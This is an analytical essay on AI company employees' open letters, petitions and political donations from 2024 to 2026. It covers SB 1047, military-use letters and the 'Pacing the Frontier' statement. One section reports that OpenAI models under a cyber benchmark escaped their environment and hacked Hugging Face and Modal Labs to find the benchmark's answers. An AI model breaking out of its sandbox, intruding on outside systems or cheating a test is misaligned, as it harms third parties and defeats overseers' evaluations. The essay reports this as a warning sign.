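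Saunders and Kokotajlo's *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024) is much longer and angrier than the staff letter. The two men wrote that they had joined OpenAI to make its systems safe, had resigned because they "lost trust" that it would develop them responsibly, and were "disappointed but not surprised" by its lobbying. Their evidence included a security breach, the firing of a colleague partly for raising security concerns, the departure of prominent safety researchers, and exit terms that put departing employees' equity at risk unless they promised never to criticize the company.

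Saunders and Kokotajlo also alleged that OpenAI had deployed GPT-4 in India too early, in violation of its internal safety procedures. This example bears most directly on the bill, whose published protocols and whistleblower protections would have made it harder for a company to ignore its own procedures without outsiders finding out. They conceded that none of the incidents had caused catastrophic harm, but argued that this was only because truly dangerous systems did not exist yet.

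Most of the rest was a rebuttal of OpenAI's letter. OpenAI wanted federal rules, but the signers replied that the federal bills it cited would not protect whistleblowers or stop a company from releasing a product that would foreseeably cause a catastrophe. They expected Congress to do nothing meaningful, and pointed out that it could override California's law if it did act. This is a good answer to the claim that a state law would get in the way of a national one. It is a weaker answer to the concern that companies might face different rules in different states until Congress acts.

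OpenAI had also warned that engineers and entrepreneurs might leave California. Saunders and Kokotajlo called this fear "contrived". The bill would have applied to any developer doing business in California, so a developer could not have avoided it just by moving its offices to Texas. They added that OpenAI had made a similar threat over the European Union's AI Act and had not carried it out.

The letter also accused Sam Altman of hypocrisy for calling for regulation and then opposing an actual bill. That charge is weaker, because a person can want regulation and still think a particular bill is bad. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz granted this point in *SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211*, but added that OpenAI had made only one specific criticism and had not promised to support the bill if legislators fixed the problem. Saunders and Kokotajlo thought Anthropic had behaved better by negotiating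 over the bill, although they disliked some of the changes it requested.

Neither man still worked at OpenAI, so their letter is not evidence of a gap between the company and its staff. The same is true of the support from Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had done research at OpenAI. *In Support of SB 1047* acknowledged that he was taking a different position from his former employer. However, former staff could describe events inside the company in far more detail than the current employees did in their September statement. Lawmakers had reason to follow up on those details, but also to remember that both letter writers had quit because they distrusted OpenAI.

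### The letter asking for a veto

*Please Veto Senate Bill 1047*, an open letter from opponents of the bill, listed 228 signatories in mid-September 2024, about twice as many as the staff letter. The signatories told Newsom that the bill would discourage investment and small businesses and stifle open-source AI models, which anyone can download and modify. They said they favored "thoughtful regulation" grounded in evidence but that SB 1047 fell short of that standard.

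Four names appear twice on the list, which leaves 224 people. Anyone could add a name through a form on the page. The first three signers were computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, and supporters of the veto often pointed to academic opposition. But only 21 signatories gave a university as their affiliation, and eight of those were students. Most of the others were founders, executives and investors, and some worked for policy groups that generally oppose regulation.

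Five signatories listed a job at a frontier AI company: three at Meta, one at Google and one at OpenAI. The OpenAI employee was Lukasz Kaiser, who co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models. A sixth, Yann LeCun, listed his professorship at New York University but was also Meta's chief AI scientist. Like their employers, all six opposed the bill.

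Kaiser and LeCun know as much about AI as almost anyone who signed the staff letter, so there were experts on both sides. Other prominent researchers were also divided. The Markup reported that by August, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of modern AI, had endorsed the bill, while Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor and former chief AI scientist at Google Cloud, had publicly opposed it.

Some signers added messages to the governor, and the better ones raised problems that the staff letter did not address. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a policy group, worried about the bill's reliance on what courts would consider reasonable care. He argued that copying everyone else would be a company's safest way to avoid liability, so developers would stop trying new safety methods. Eric Auld of Together AI, a company that hosts open models, wrote that nobody yet knew the right safety standards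 and that they probably depended on how people used a model. Surya Ganguli, a Stanford professor, also wanted the state to regulate uses of AI, not the release of open models.

Jeffrey Quesnelle, founder of the open-source developer Nous Research, wrote that his company had already begun moving its offices out of California because of the bill. The fear of departures therefore had some basis, though this was only one company. Saunders and Kokotajlo's legal point still stands, since moving offices would not have exempted a covered developer from a law that applied to anyone doing business in the state.

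At OpenAI, 15 known employees signed for the bill and one signed against it. These counts are not a reliable measure of staff opinion, because the organizers of the staff letter sought signers from frontier companies, while the veto letter mostly attracted start-ups and investors. OpenAI employees who agreed with the company also had little reason to sign anything, because its lobbyists were already making the case.

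### Google and OpenAI staff on military uses

In February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI wrote a letter that did not call for legislation. They were responding to a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Officials were threatening to force the company to cooperate by using the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government direct private industry.

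The employees titled their letter "We Will Not Be Divided". They hoped that leaders of both companies would "put aside their differences and stand together" and continue to refuse permission for the same two uses (Engadget, *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*). They believed that officials were playing on each company's fear that its rival would yield. The tactic depended on neither company knowing what the other would do, so the employees wrote jointly to create "shared understanding and solidarity" (TechRadar, *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*).

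The reasoning behind this plan is sensible. Suppose Google would rather refuse the military's terms but expects OpenAI to accept them. Google would then lose a contract by refusing, without preventing the use it objects to. If each company knew that the other would refuse, both might do so. But the plan had a weakness, since employees do not sign contracts with the Pentagon. Google could learn from their signatures what some OpenAI staff wanted, but not what Altman would do.

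The number of signers grew quickly, so news reports give different figures. Lee (2026) counted 176 people from Google and 47 from OpenAI on Friday, February 27. Engadget reported more than 450 in total, roughly half of whom signed by name. By Saturday, 573 Google employees and 93 OpenAI employees had signed, all confirmed as current staff, according to Mr Branding's *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026). Fortune (2026) put the total at nearly 900 in March. Lee reported that the organizers had also invited former employees, and that all signers had to verify their identity, even if they remained anonymous in public.

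More than 100 Google AI employees also wrote privately to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, who had already expressed support for Anthropic's position. They asked for similar limits on Google's Gemini models, as The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance* reported, citing the New York Times.

OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's negotiations collapsing. Fortune wrote that OpenAI had "seemingly" accepted terms that Anthropic had rejected. Dario Amodei called OpenAI's approach "safety theater" and said Altman's public statements about it were lies. The signers had asked their leaders to "continue to refuse", so they believed at the time that their companies still agreed with them. If the deal permitted either of the two uses, OpenAI departed from the signers' position when it signed.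 If the deal effectively ruled them out, the signers got much of what they wanted at OpenAI, although the companies had not stood together. Amodei's accusation does not settle which is true, because he was running the competitor that had just lost the work.

In March, some Google and OpenAI employees went on to back Anthropic's legal fight with an amicus brief, a filing in which people outside a case offer the court their views. They signed it in a personal capacity.

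Around April 27, more than 560 Google employees asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified military work, according to *Tech Workers Urge Google to Withhold AI from Military Use* (Miller, 2026). This went further than the February letter, which had objected to two uses. The signers reasoned that harmful uses could occur on classified projects without employees' knowledge, so a promise to avoid those uses would be hard for employees to check. *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use* (ICTbusiness) reports that the signers included more than 20 directors, vice presidents and senior DeepMind researchers. Google was by then reportedly close to a deal that would let the department use Gemini.

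Staff pressure had worked at Google before. In 2018 thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used machine learning to analyze drone footage. Google let the contract expire and published principles for its use of AI. Neither step required legislation, and Google could have met the 2026 demands without it too.

The military letters are therefore weak evidence of what staff think about regulation. A signer may want Congress to ban autonomous weapons, or may distrust the government so much after the threats against Anthropic that new federal powers over AI seem dangerous. The SB 1047 signers, by contrast, wanted a rule that would bind both their employer and its competitors, even if their employer disagreed. A law would also have eased the worry behind "We Will Not Be Divided", because companies would not have had to guess whether their rivals would accept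 the same limits.

### Amazon's unnamed signers

Amazon employees published another letter to their management in late November 2025. More than 1,000 people signed, from IT support technicians to cashiers at Whole Foods, Amazon's grocery chain, but the public list omitted their names. They warned that the company's "warp-speed approach" to AI would damage democracy, jobs and the planet, according to *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter* (Paoli, 2025).

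In an open letter, Amazon employees demanded that the company publish a plan to run all its data centers on renewable energy, give workers a say in how it uses AI, and pledge that its AI would not serve violence, surveillance or mass deportation. Amazon called the claim that it had abandoned its climate goals "categorically false" and pointed to its investments in nuclear and renewable energy. Its response addressed the climate complaint but not the pledge on surveillance.

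Anonymity probably drew signers who would otherwise have stayed silent. Amazon had announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts the month before, so workers who feared losing their jobs had good reason not to put their names to criticism of the chief executive. But outsiders could not tell how many signers worked on AI or had seen the projects they were criticizing. A cashier's opinion about automation is worth hearing, but it is a different kind of evidence from an engineer's account of a surveillance product. The SB 1047 letter also had anonymous signers, but enough people gave their names and employers for a reporter to count the dissenters at each company.

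### What the number of signers can show

These letters are good evidence that some staff disagree with their employers. One genuine signature is enough to disprove a claim that everyone at a company agrees with its lobbying, and there were 37 in September 2024. The letters also put the dissenters' reasons in writing, so legislators can check them and opponents can answer them.

They are poor evidence of how common the dissent is. The signature rate, meaning the share of employees who signed out of all those who could have, was tiny in every case:

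| Letter | Company | Signers | Approximate workforce | Signature rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, September 2024 | OpenAI | 15 | More than 770 | Under 2% |
| Amazon letter, November 2025 | Amazon | Over 1,000 | 1.53 million | About 0.07% |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", February 28, 2026 | Google | 573 | 187,000 | 0.3% |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", February 28, 2026 | OpenAI | 93 | 4,500 | 2% |
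| Classified work, April 2026 | Google | Over 560 | 187,000 | 0.3% |

The workforce figures are rough. OpenAI's headcount is from November 2023, and the company kept growing, so the true rate for SB 1047 was even lower. Google's figure is from mid-2025 and includes salespeople and many others who don't work on AI. The rate among DeepMind researchers could be far higher, but calculating it would require the number of signers and employees at DeepMind alone.

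A low signing rate does not mean the other employees sided with management. Some surely did, but others may have missed the letter, disliked a sentence in it or worried about their careers.

An increase in signatures from one letter to another also doesn't necessarily mean that dissent is growing. Six times as many OpenAI employees signed in February 2026 as in September 2024, but the company had several times as many employees by then, and the later letter was about refusing to help with mass surveillance rather than supporting a state safety bill.

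Occasionally a letter comes close to measuring staff opinion. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, 738 of the company's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Because 96 percent signed, the views of the rest could hardly change the result. Even so, some employees may have signed because nearly all their colleagues were signing.

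## The 2026 staff letter that companies endorsed

On July 28, 2026, employees of AI companies published Pacing the Frontier, a statement asking the US government to help prepare for a possible slowdown in AI development. It had 1,134 signers by early counts, ten times as many as the SB 1047 letter. Google, OpenAI and Meta had fought SB 1047, but OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed Pacing the Frontier, and Anthropic's chief executive signed it.

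### What the letter asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is only a few sentences long. It says that companies may soon automate AI research, after which AI could improve faster than people can understand or control it. Society may then need "the option to buy time" for work on safety, security and oversight. But competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody has the means to slow everyone down together. The signers therefore asked the US government to back an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI ...".

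That was their only request. They did not ask any company to slow down in July 2026, and they named no date or level of danger at which a slowdown should begin. Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, compared pausing to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that nobody can turn off. *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes this comparison and also quotes Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures. Ball wrote that most of the signers he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown that would still leave progress much faster than it was at the time.

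The distinction was easy to miss. CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) opens by reporting that staff had urged the government to slow AI development. In August, Senator Bernie Sanders told Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to pause development immediately, citing both the letter and the companies' past promises to stop if their models became too dangerous. He fairly described the scientists' request as a "pause button", but they had not asked anyone to use it.

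The letter does not specify the tools, so a signer could support it and still reject all of the proposals described here. Samuel Hammond, a policy commentator whom Mowshowitz quotes at length, suggested an agreement under the Defense Production Act. It would give the leading labs a narrow exemption from antitrust law, which could otherwise bar them from agreeing to slow down. The labs would share safety practices, pay for an independent body to test models and monitor their internal use, and accept a protocol for coordinated delays. The letter had called for an international effort, but Hammond left the question of China for later. Other proposals would have companies reserve a minimum share of their computing power for safety work, or make a documented case that a system is safe.

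### The incident that preceded it

Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organize the letter, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* (2026). Encode had sponsored SB 1047. The letter came out a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face.

OpenAI had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether AI can exploit real software flaws. It had made the models less likely to refuse dangerous tasks for the test. The models found a previously unknown flaw in a program that stores software packages, gained extra privileges and reached a machine with internet access. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's answers and broke into its systems.

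In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to the test. The agents had also hacked at least one other company, Modal Labs. Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

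The letter does not mention any of this, and cheating on a benchmark falls far short of automating AI research. But the incident made losing control of a model much less hypothetical. A data engineer at Meta called the incident "a clear and undeniable warning sign" in a comment on the signature page.

The letter referred to "work already underway to monitor frontier model releases". In the previous two months, the Trump administration had begun restricting new models. Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), Mowshowitz reads the phrase as a way to pitch the staff's request to the White House as an extension of its own policy.

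### Who signed

The letter had 1,134 signers on July 28 and 1,293 on the morning of July 30, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* (2026). By August 2 it had 1,324 (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026).

The most detailed count comes from akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list that a user of the code-sharing site GitHub saved on July 28. Of the 1,134 signers, 867 gave their names and 267 were anonymous. Anthropic employees made up almost half the list. Later that day, Andrew Trask, an AI researcher, divided updated numbers of signers by the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn. Mowshowitz published the results:

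| Company | Signers in the saved copy | Signers in Trask's count | LinkedIn headcount | Signature rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 199 | 10,219 (DeepMind only) | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | Not counted | Not counted | Not calculated |

The other 18 signers in the saved copy came from smaller AI developers such as Thinking Machines and from companies with only a few signers, including Microsoft and Amazon.

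Trask's rates are less precise than they look. LinkedIn headcounts rely on users' profiles, so they can include contractors and people who have left, and they miss employees without a profile. OpenAI's workforce was about 4,500 at the time of the February letter on military uses, far below its LinkedIn headcount. The company may have grown that much in five months, but using the February figure would raise its signature rate to almost 8 percent. Trask also counted signers with a text search of the web page, which could have picked up extra mentions of a company in job titles and comments.

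The Google figure has a bigger problem because Trask divided by DeepMind's headcount alone, while the 199 people listed under Google include some who work on Google Cloud and hardware. If half of the 199 worked at DeepMind, its rate would be about 1 percent. For all of Google, which has roughly 187,000 employees, the rate is about 0.1 percent.

None of the rates measures the share of AI researchers who signed. The signers include recruiters, account executives and a company lawyer, and the headcounts include many more people in such jobs. Separating out the researchers would be difficult because many signers gave only their employer's name or the title "Member of Technical Staff", which covers several kinds of work. Mowshowitz thought the organizers had concentrated on senior employees and that far more than 4 percent of the best-known people had signed, so the rate among prominent researchers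 was probably much higher than the rate in the table.

Comparing signing rates across companies is also risky. Anthropic employees could sign knowing that their chief executive had signed, while Google employees had several senior colleagues on the list but no endorsement from the company. Anthropic's higher rate may reflect more concern about AI, less fear of signing, or better organizing.

As with the earlier letters, people who did not sign were not necessarily opposed, so support at Anthropic could in principle have been anywhere from 9.8 to 100 percent. Trask's count came within a day of publication, and some employees may have thought the letter too weak, or agreed with its aim but distrusted the US government. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had called two weeks before the letter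 for a US watchdog able to coordinate a slowdown. Yet Nolan, The Decoder and Notebookcheck name neither him nor Altman among the senior signers.

### Did staff disagree with their employers?

Anthropic and OpenAI agreed with the staff who signed the letter about its request. Anthropic said it supported the letter and noted that its chief executive, several co-founders and senior staff had signed. OpenAI said that AI might eventually accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and chief research officer, Mark Chen, both signed.

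Anthropic had taken this position well before its staff signed, in a June 4 report arguing that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. According to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic calls for global slowdown in advanced AI development* (2026), the company said a global slowdown would "likely be a good thing", which is a stronger statement than any in the staff letter.

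Google's and Meta's positions are less clear. When CNN asked for comment, Meta declined and Google did not immediately respond. Hassabis's plan suggests that Google's AI leadership was sympathetic, but he published it as a personal manifesto. The signers from Google included Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Anca Dragan, its head of AI safety and alignment, but their signatures do not commit the company either.

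Meta is the company most likely to disagree with its staff who signed the letter. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026) reports that on the day Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed, Zuckerberg complained that rival labs' talk about AI was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". He told the New York Times that controlling AI tightly would mean "abandoning our values". He wanted to make powerful AI widely available so that a few companies and governments could not control it. A system for pacing development would probably give some government or industry body power over the leading labs, which is close to what he feared. But he was arguing about who should have access to AI, and neither he nor Meta rejected the letter's request. Nothing Meta said in July proves that its 62 signers disagreed with the company, though they may have.

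A few days earlier, however, Google and Meta had signed a different letter, which supported openly released models. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) lists them, with Microsoft and OpenAI, among the companies that Nvidia's chief executive rallied behind it. The two letters are compatible, and OpenAI backed both. But the earlier one shows that Google and Meta were willing to sign public letters on AI policy as companies, so their silence about pacing may have been a choice. CNN's story appeared only a day after the staff letter, though, and they may not have had time to respond.

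No one from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, seems to have signed, and the company made no statement on the letter, so its position can't be compared with its staff's. Mowshowitz called it the only company "conspicuously missing". The closest thing to a company position was Musk's suggestion on July 23 that rival labs should review each other's models before release, with the government stepping in only as a last resort (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). Musk also endorsed Hassabis's idea of a standards body, according to CNN.

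### What the signers wanted

The signers agreed on one sentence, but they had different reasons for signing it. Seventy of them left public comments, which akrolsmir copied. They ranged from doubts about slowing down at all to fear of what would happen without a slowdown:

| Signer | Employer | View |
|---|---|---|
| Danny Sawyer | Google | Pacing could do more harm than good, but a planned attempt is better than a rushed one |
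| Jeremy Hadfield | Anthropic | The current pace is not yet dangerous, but the option to slow down is worth having |
| Dylan Moore | OpenAI | The US should not slow down while its competitors advance |
| Jason Wolfe | OpenAI | Start with more transparency at home while building the means for international coordination |
| Francesca Surraco | Anthropic | Governments should regulate frontier AI now, with binding rules |
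| David Clyde | OpenAI | Every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future is frightening |
| Micah Carroll | OpenAI | The world may soon want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban |

Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that the signers he had spoken to "don't want a pause". That was probably true of many signers, but not all of them. Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, said he would press a "magic button" to slow AI capabilities globally that day, according to The AI Daily Brief (2026).

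They also disagreed about who should be in charge. John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and later became chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI said he did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not be excessive. His colleague Joseph Krisciunas called his endorsement "conflicted", because he was wary both of governments using powerful AI and of companies capturing their regulators. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines worried that many plans for a slowdown would concentrate power, but he signed partly because he thought a crisis would produce a worse plan.

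A company can endorse the letter and still disagree with many of the people who signed it, so these comments help measure the gaps between staff and employers. OpenAI said the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Clyde wanted governments or companies to negotiate a slowdown soon, and Roon would have slowed capabilities that day. At least a few OpenAI employees appear to have wanted a slowdown sooner than their employer did. Swante Scholz of Google was openly critical, writing, "I worry my company is contributing to AI race dynamics".

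But only about 6 percent of the signers commented, and they were self-selected. A legislator could cite the list as evidence that more than a thousand employees wanted the government to prepare, but not that so many wanted a ban, Surraco's binding rules, or Schulman's voluntary ones.

### Was the wording too soft?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risk that superintelligent AI will destroy humanity, went through the letter clause by clause. He was glad it existed and liked its frankness about automated AI research and its clear request for help, but he thought it badly understated the danger.

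The letter opens by noting that a dramatically better future is "not guaranteed". Soares replied that some experts put the chance of AI destroying civilization at 2 to 20 percent and others above 90 percent. He argued that if engineers disagreed this much about a bridge, someone would close it immediately.

Soares also thought "emerging risks" was ambiguous. A reader might think of hacking incidents like the one at Hugging Face, while many signers were thinking of AI systems that could replace humanity. He doubted that the "security measures" in the next clause would be any use against a machine that kept making itself smarter. He would have written that society may need the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". He argued that the signers could be blunt about the rest because the word "may" already kept them from claiming too much.

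Mowshowitz agreed with much of this and preferred Soares's version of that clause, but he defended the final text because the word "stop" would have lost it many signatures. The softer wording let people sign even if they thought a slowdown was premature or did not share a particular view of the risks. He thought the organizers had said about as much as they could while keeping so many important signatories.

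Nobody tested a blunter version, so the size of this effect is a guess. The comments do support Mowshowitz, though, since Sawyer and Hadfield would have had good reason to refuse a letter calling for an immediate stop. But signing Soares's version would have told lawmakers much more about how dangerous the signer thought the work was.

### Who persuaded whom?

One interpretation is that pressure from staff led the companies to endorse the statement. Notebookcheck reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it only after it went live. By then it had more than a thousand signers, including people the companies could not easily replace. OpenAI would have found it awkward to reject a petition that its own chief scientist had signed. Almost all of its employees had also threatened to leave in November 2023, which showed that they could put serious pressure on its leadership.

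The other is that the companies endorsed a request that committed them to very little. The letter asked Washington to act, and a company could endorse it without agreeing to slow down, admit inspectors or share information with its rivals. Anthropic had asked for much the same in June, and Altman said he had already discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. Critics also suspected that large labs were using safety to keep smaller competitors out, although The Next Web notes that nobody had proved this motive.

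Altman's account could support the view that the letter was a staff effort or that the company helped write it. Axios first reported him as saying that OpenAI helped shape the petition's language, but a later Axios article credits OpenAI researchers. If researchers helped write it in a personal capacity, the letter was still largely a staff effort, but if the company's policy or communications teams negotiated the text, OpenAI later endorsed something it had helped to write. Soares assumed that communications teams had fought over the wording but offered no evidence.

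Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, had a simpler complaint: "It is their company. They could just stop." The signers answered that a lab that slowed down alone would fall behind its rivals, which would build the dangerous systems anyway.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, rejected this answer after the Hugging Face breach. He argued that the situation had become dangerous enough for a lab to stop alone, and that one lab stopping would make it easier for the others to do the same. Mowshowitz did not yet agree, but was less sure than two weeks earlier.

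Competition may have prevented a company from stopping alone, but it did not prevent the labs from starting to design a joint mechanism themselves, as Schulman suggested. In September, Bores and colleagues asked them to do this. Antitrust law was an obstacle to the final agreement, but much less of one to publishing a proposal.

The letter may still have made coordination easier. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote that coordination becomes possible once people at each lab, in both the US and China, know that the others want to slow down too. Employees had used the same reasoning in "We Will Not Be Divided". People can learn this from a thousand signatures whether or not a company's lawyers approved the text.

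Anthropic's June report came before the letter, which suggests that the letter didn't change the company's position, though staff could have influenced the report internally. The evidence on OpenAI is more mixed. The Hugging Face breach alarmed both Altman and his researchers, so it may have changed their minds without either persuading the other. Early drafts of the letter and a record of when OpenAI's management first saw one would help settle the question.

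The administration was harder to persuade. In September, Axios quoted its objection: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The signers had not asked for a pause, and competition between countries was one reason they wanted an international effort.

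## Political donations and protest inside OpenAI

In July 2026, the month OpenAI endorsed Pacing the Frontier, election filings showed that two OpenAI researchers had given $205,000 to a super PAC opposing one that the company's president had funded. Some of their colleagues had spent May pressing management to explain how close the company was to the super PAC the president had funded.

That group, Leading the Future, started in 2025 with money from Greg Brockman, his wife Anna and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that it has spent millions against candidates who want stricter AI rules, though the group says it supports federal regulation and opposes only policies that would stifle innovation. Its opponent, Guardrails Alliance, launched in June 2026 with backing from tech workers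 and unions. *Guardrails Alliance* (Constantin, 2026) described a $5 million super PAC, but by June 30 the group had raised $741,778, while Leading the Future had raised $75.8 million.

### What election filings show about employers

US political committees must ask donors for their employer and occupation and report the answers to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which publishes them. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) lists Brockman as president and co-founder of OpenAI, with a gift of $12.5 million in September 2025. Anna Brockman gave the same amount on the same day, but in the space for her employer, the committee wrote that it had requested the information. A search of the filing for OpenAI therefore finds only half of the couple's $25 million.

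Even Brockman's half can distort a total for OpenAI employees. An early count by Transformer, a publication that tracks AI money in politics, put their donations at $12.6 million, and his single gift made up 99 percent of that.

The employer field can also be wrong. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* describes a donor whose filings listed OpenAI on $17,500 of gifts, although that person had left for Anthropic in 2024. A later copy of Transformer's tracker lists an Anthropic researcher as both "Daniel Ziegler" and "Ziegler Daniel", so a count by name would treat one large donor as two. Google DeepMind staff may give their employer as "Google" or "Google DeepMind". Transformer's total of $274,451 for Google leaves out a $250,000 gift from a DeepMind engineer, apparently because the tracker lists DeepMind separately.

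The FEC lists a donor by name only once that person's gifts reach $200, so reporters mostly can't connect smaller gifts, such as an engineer's $50 to a candidate, to OpenAI. Some nonprofits can keep much larger donors secret. Build American AI, an affiliate of Leading the Future, doesn't have to disclose its funders, and neither does Public First Action, which is on the other side of the debate over AI regulation.

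### Why a donation is a stronger signal than a signature

Signing a letter is free, and many signers of Pacing the Frontier withheld their names. Donating takes money, and donors who pass the $200 threshold are publicly named. A person can legally give a candidate up to $3,500 per election, or $7,000 across a primary and a general election, and many AI company staff gave the maximum. Transformer found that Anthropic employees who gave directly to campaigns gave a median total of $6,500. Super PACs can accept gifts of any size.

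The donations may be a small expense for the employees who make them. Pay at these companies often reaches the high hundreds of thousands of dollars, and many employees also own valuable shares. A $7,000 donation is less than 1 percent of an $800,000 salary. Donating may also carry little career risk. Sneha Revanur, the president of Encode, told Fearn that the gifts suggested OpenAI staff felt able to "criticize and even flatly oppose the actions of their leaders".

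A donation is also harder to interpret than a signature on the 2024 staff letter, which asked a governor to sign a specific bill. Someone who gave to Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, may have supported that law, agreed with him on other issues, or resented the millions that Leading the Future was spending to defeat him.

Donors also do not all decide independently. In several threads on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, users urged others to support particular candidates, including Bores and Scott Wiener, who was running for Congress in San Francisco. Transformer suggests that effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money where it will do the most good, influenced many of these gifts. It also discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, some of whose employees gave to the same candidates.

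### Brockman's money and his employees' money

The most useful comparison comes from Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*, an analysis for the San Francisco news site Mission Local. They used federal filings from January 2025 to June 2026:

| Company | Senior executive | Staff gifts to pro-regulation super PACs | Staff gifts to Bores | Staff gifts to Wiener |
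|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Brockman and his wife: $25 million to Leading the Future | $405,000 from two people | $86,000 from 16 people | $93,000 from 17 people |
| Anthropic | Amodei: $1 million to Public First | About $3 million from six people | $254,000 from 45 people | $200,000 from 34 people |
| Google DeepMind | None reported | $250,000 from one person | Not reported | About $19,000 from four people |

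The Brockmans gave Leading the Future about 43 times as much as all the OpenAI staff gifts in the table combined. Press reports use the figure of $50 million in two ways. The couple promised Leading the Future $50 million and had paid half. Mission Local reports that they gave $50 million, but that total includes money for MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump.

Almost all the money that OpenAI staff gave to super PACs came from Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer who has worked on reducing AI's harms to society. He gave $200,000 to Guardrails Alliance and $200,000 to Dream NYC, which supported Bores. He told WIRED that years of safety research could go to waste unless it led to rules that hold companies accountable.

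WIRED reported that seven OpenAI employees had given Guardrails Alliance more than $215,000, which made the revolt sound broader than the filings showed. Cerón Uribe gave 93 percent of the $215,000. As Fearn explains, the group's filing confirmed only that gift and $5,000 from another researcher, Gabriel Wu. Guardrails Alliance itself named two more $5,000 donors and said that at least three others would appear in later filings, so all seven may well have given.

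The gifts to candidates came from more people, because the legal limit stops one person from dominating the total. The sixteen donors to Bores were still only about 0.15 percent of OpenAI's LinkedIn headcount in July, or about 0.36 percent of the smaller workforce reported in February. Neither figure is a true participation rate, because AI companies employ many foreign citizens without permanent residence, whom US law bars from donating.

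Some employees gave to both candidates, so the 16 donors to Bores and the 17 to Wiener add up to fewer than 33 people. The early Transformer list named eight OpenAI donors to Bores and nine to Wiener, but six people were on both lists, so there were only 11 in all. Some donors also appear in other kinds of evidence. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, gave to both candidates, was one of the $5,000 donors that Guardrails Alliance named, and later signed Pacing the Frontier with a comment.

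Mission Local's article puts the Wiener total at $93,000, but its chart appears to show $86,000. Fearn reports that Cerón Uribe gave Wiener $14,000, which is $7,000 over the usual limit. The gap between the two totals is also $7,000, so the higher one may include an excess gift that the campaign had to return, or count the same gift twice. Wiener's itemized filings would show whether either explanation is right.

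These donors were opposing their president's group, which is different from opposing their employer. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) says that the company has given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns. By early summer the company supported the RAISE Act, so a June gift to the law's sponsor fitted its position quite well. A gift to Wiener in 2025, while OpenAI was asking California for an easier way to comply with the state's rules, is better evidence of disagreement with the company. Totals that combine 18 months of donations can't separate these two kinds of gift.

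OpenAI executives also differed in their political donations. Sam Altman gave $7,000 to Senator Mark Warner, who introduced an AI security bill in 2026, and OpenAI employees gave Warner another $18,000.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

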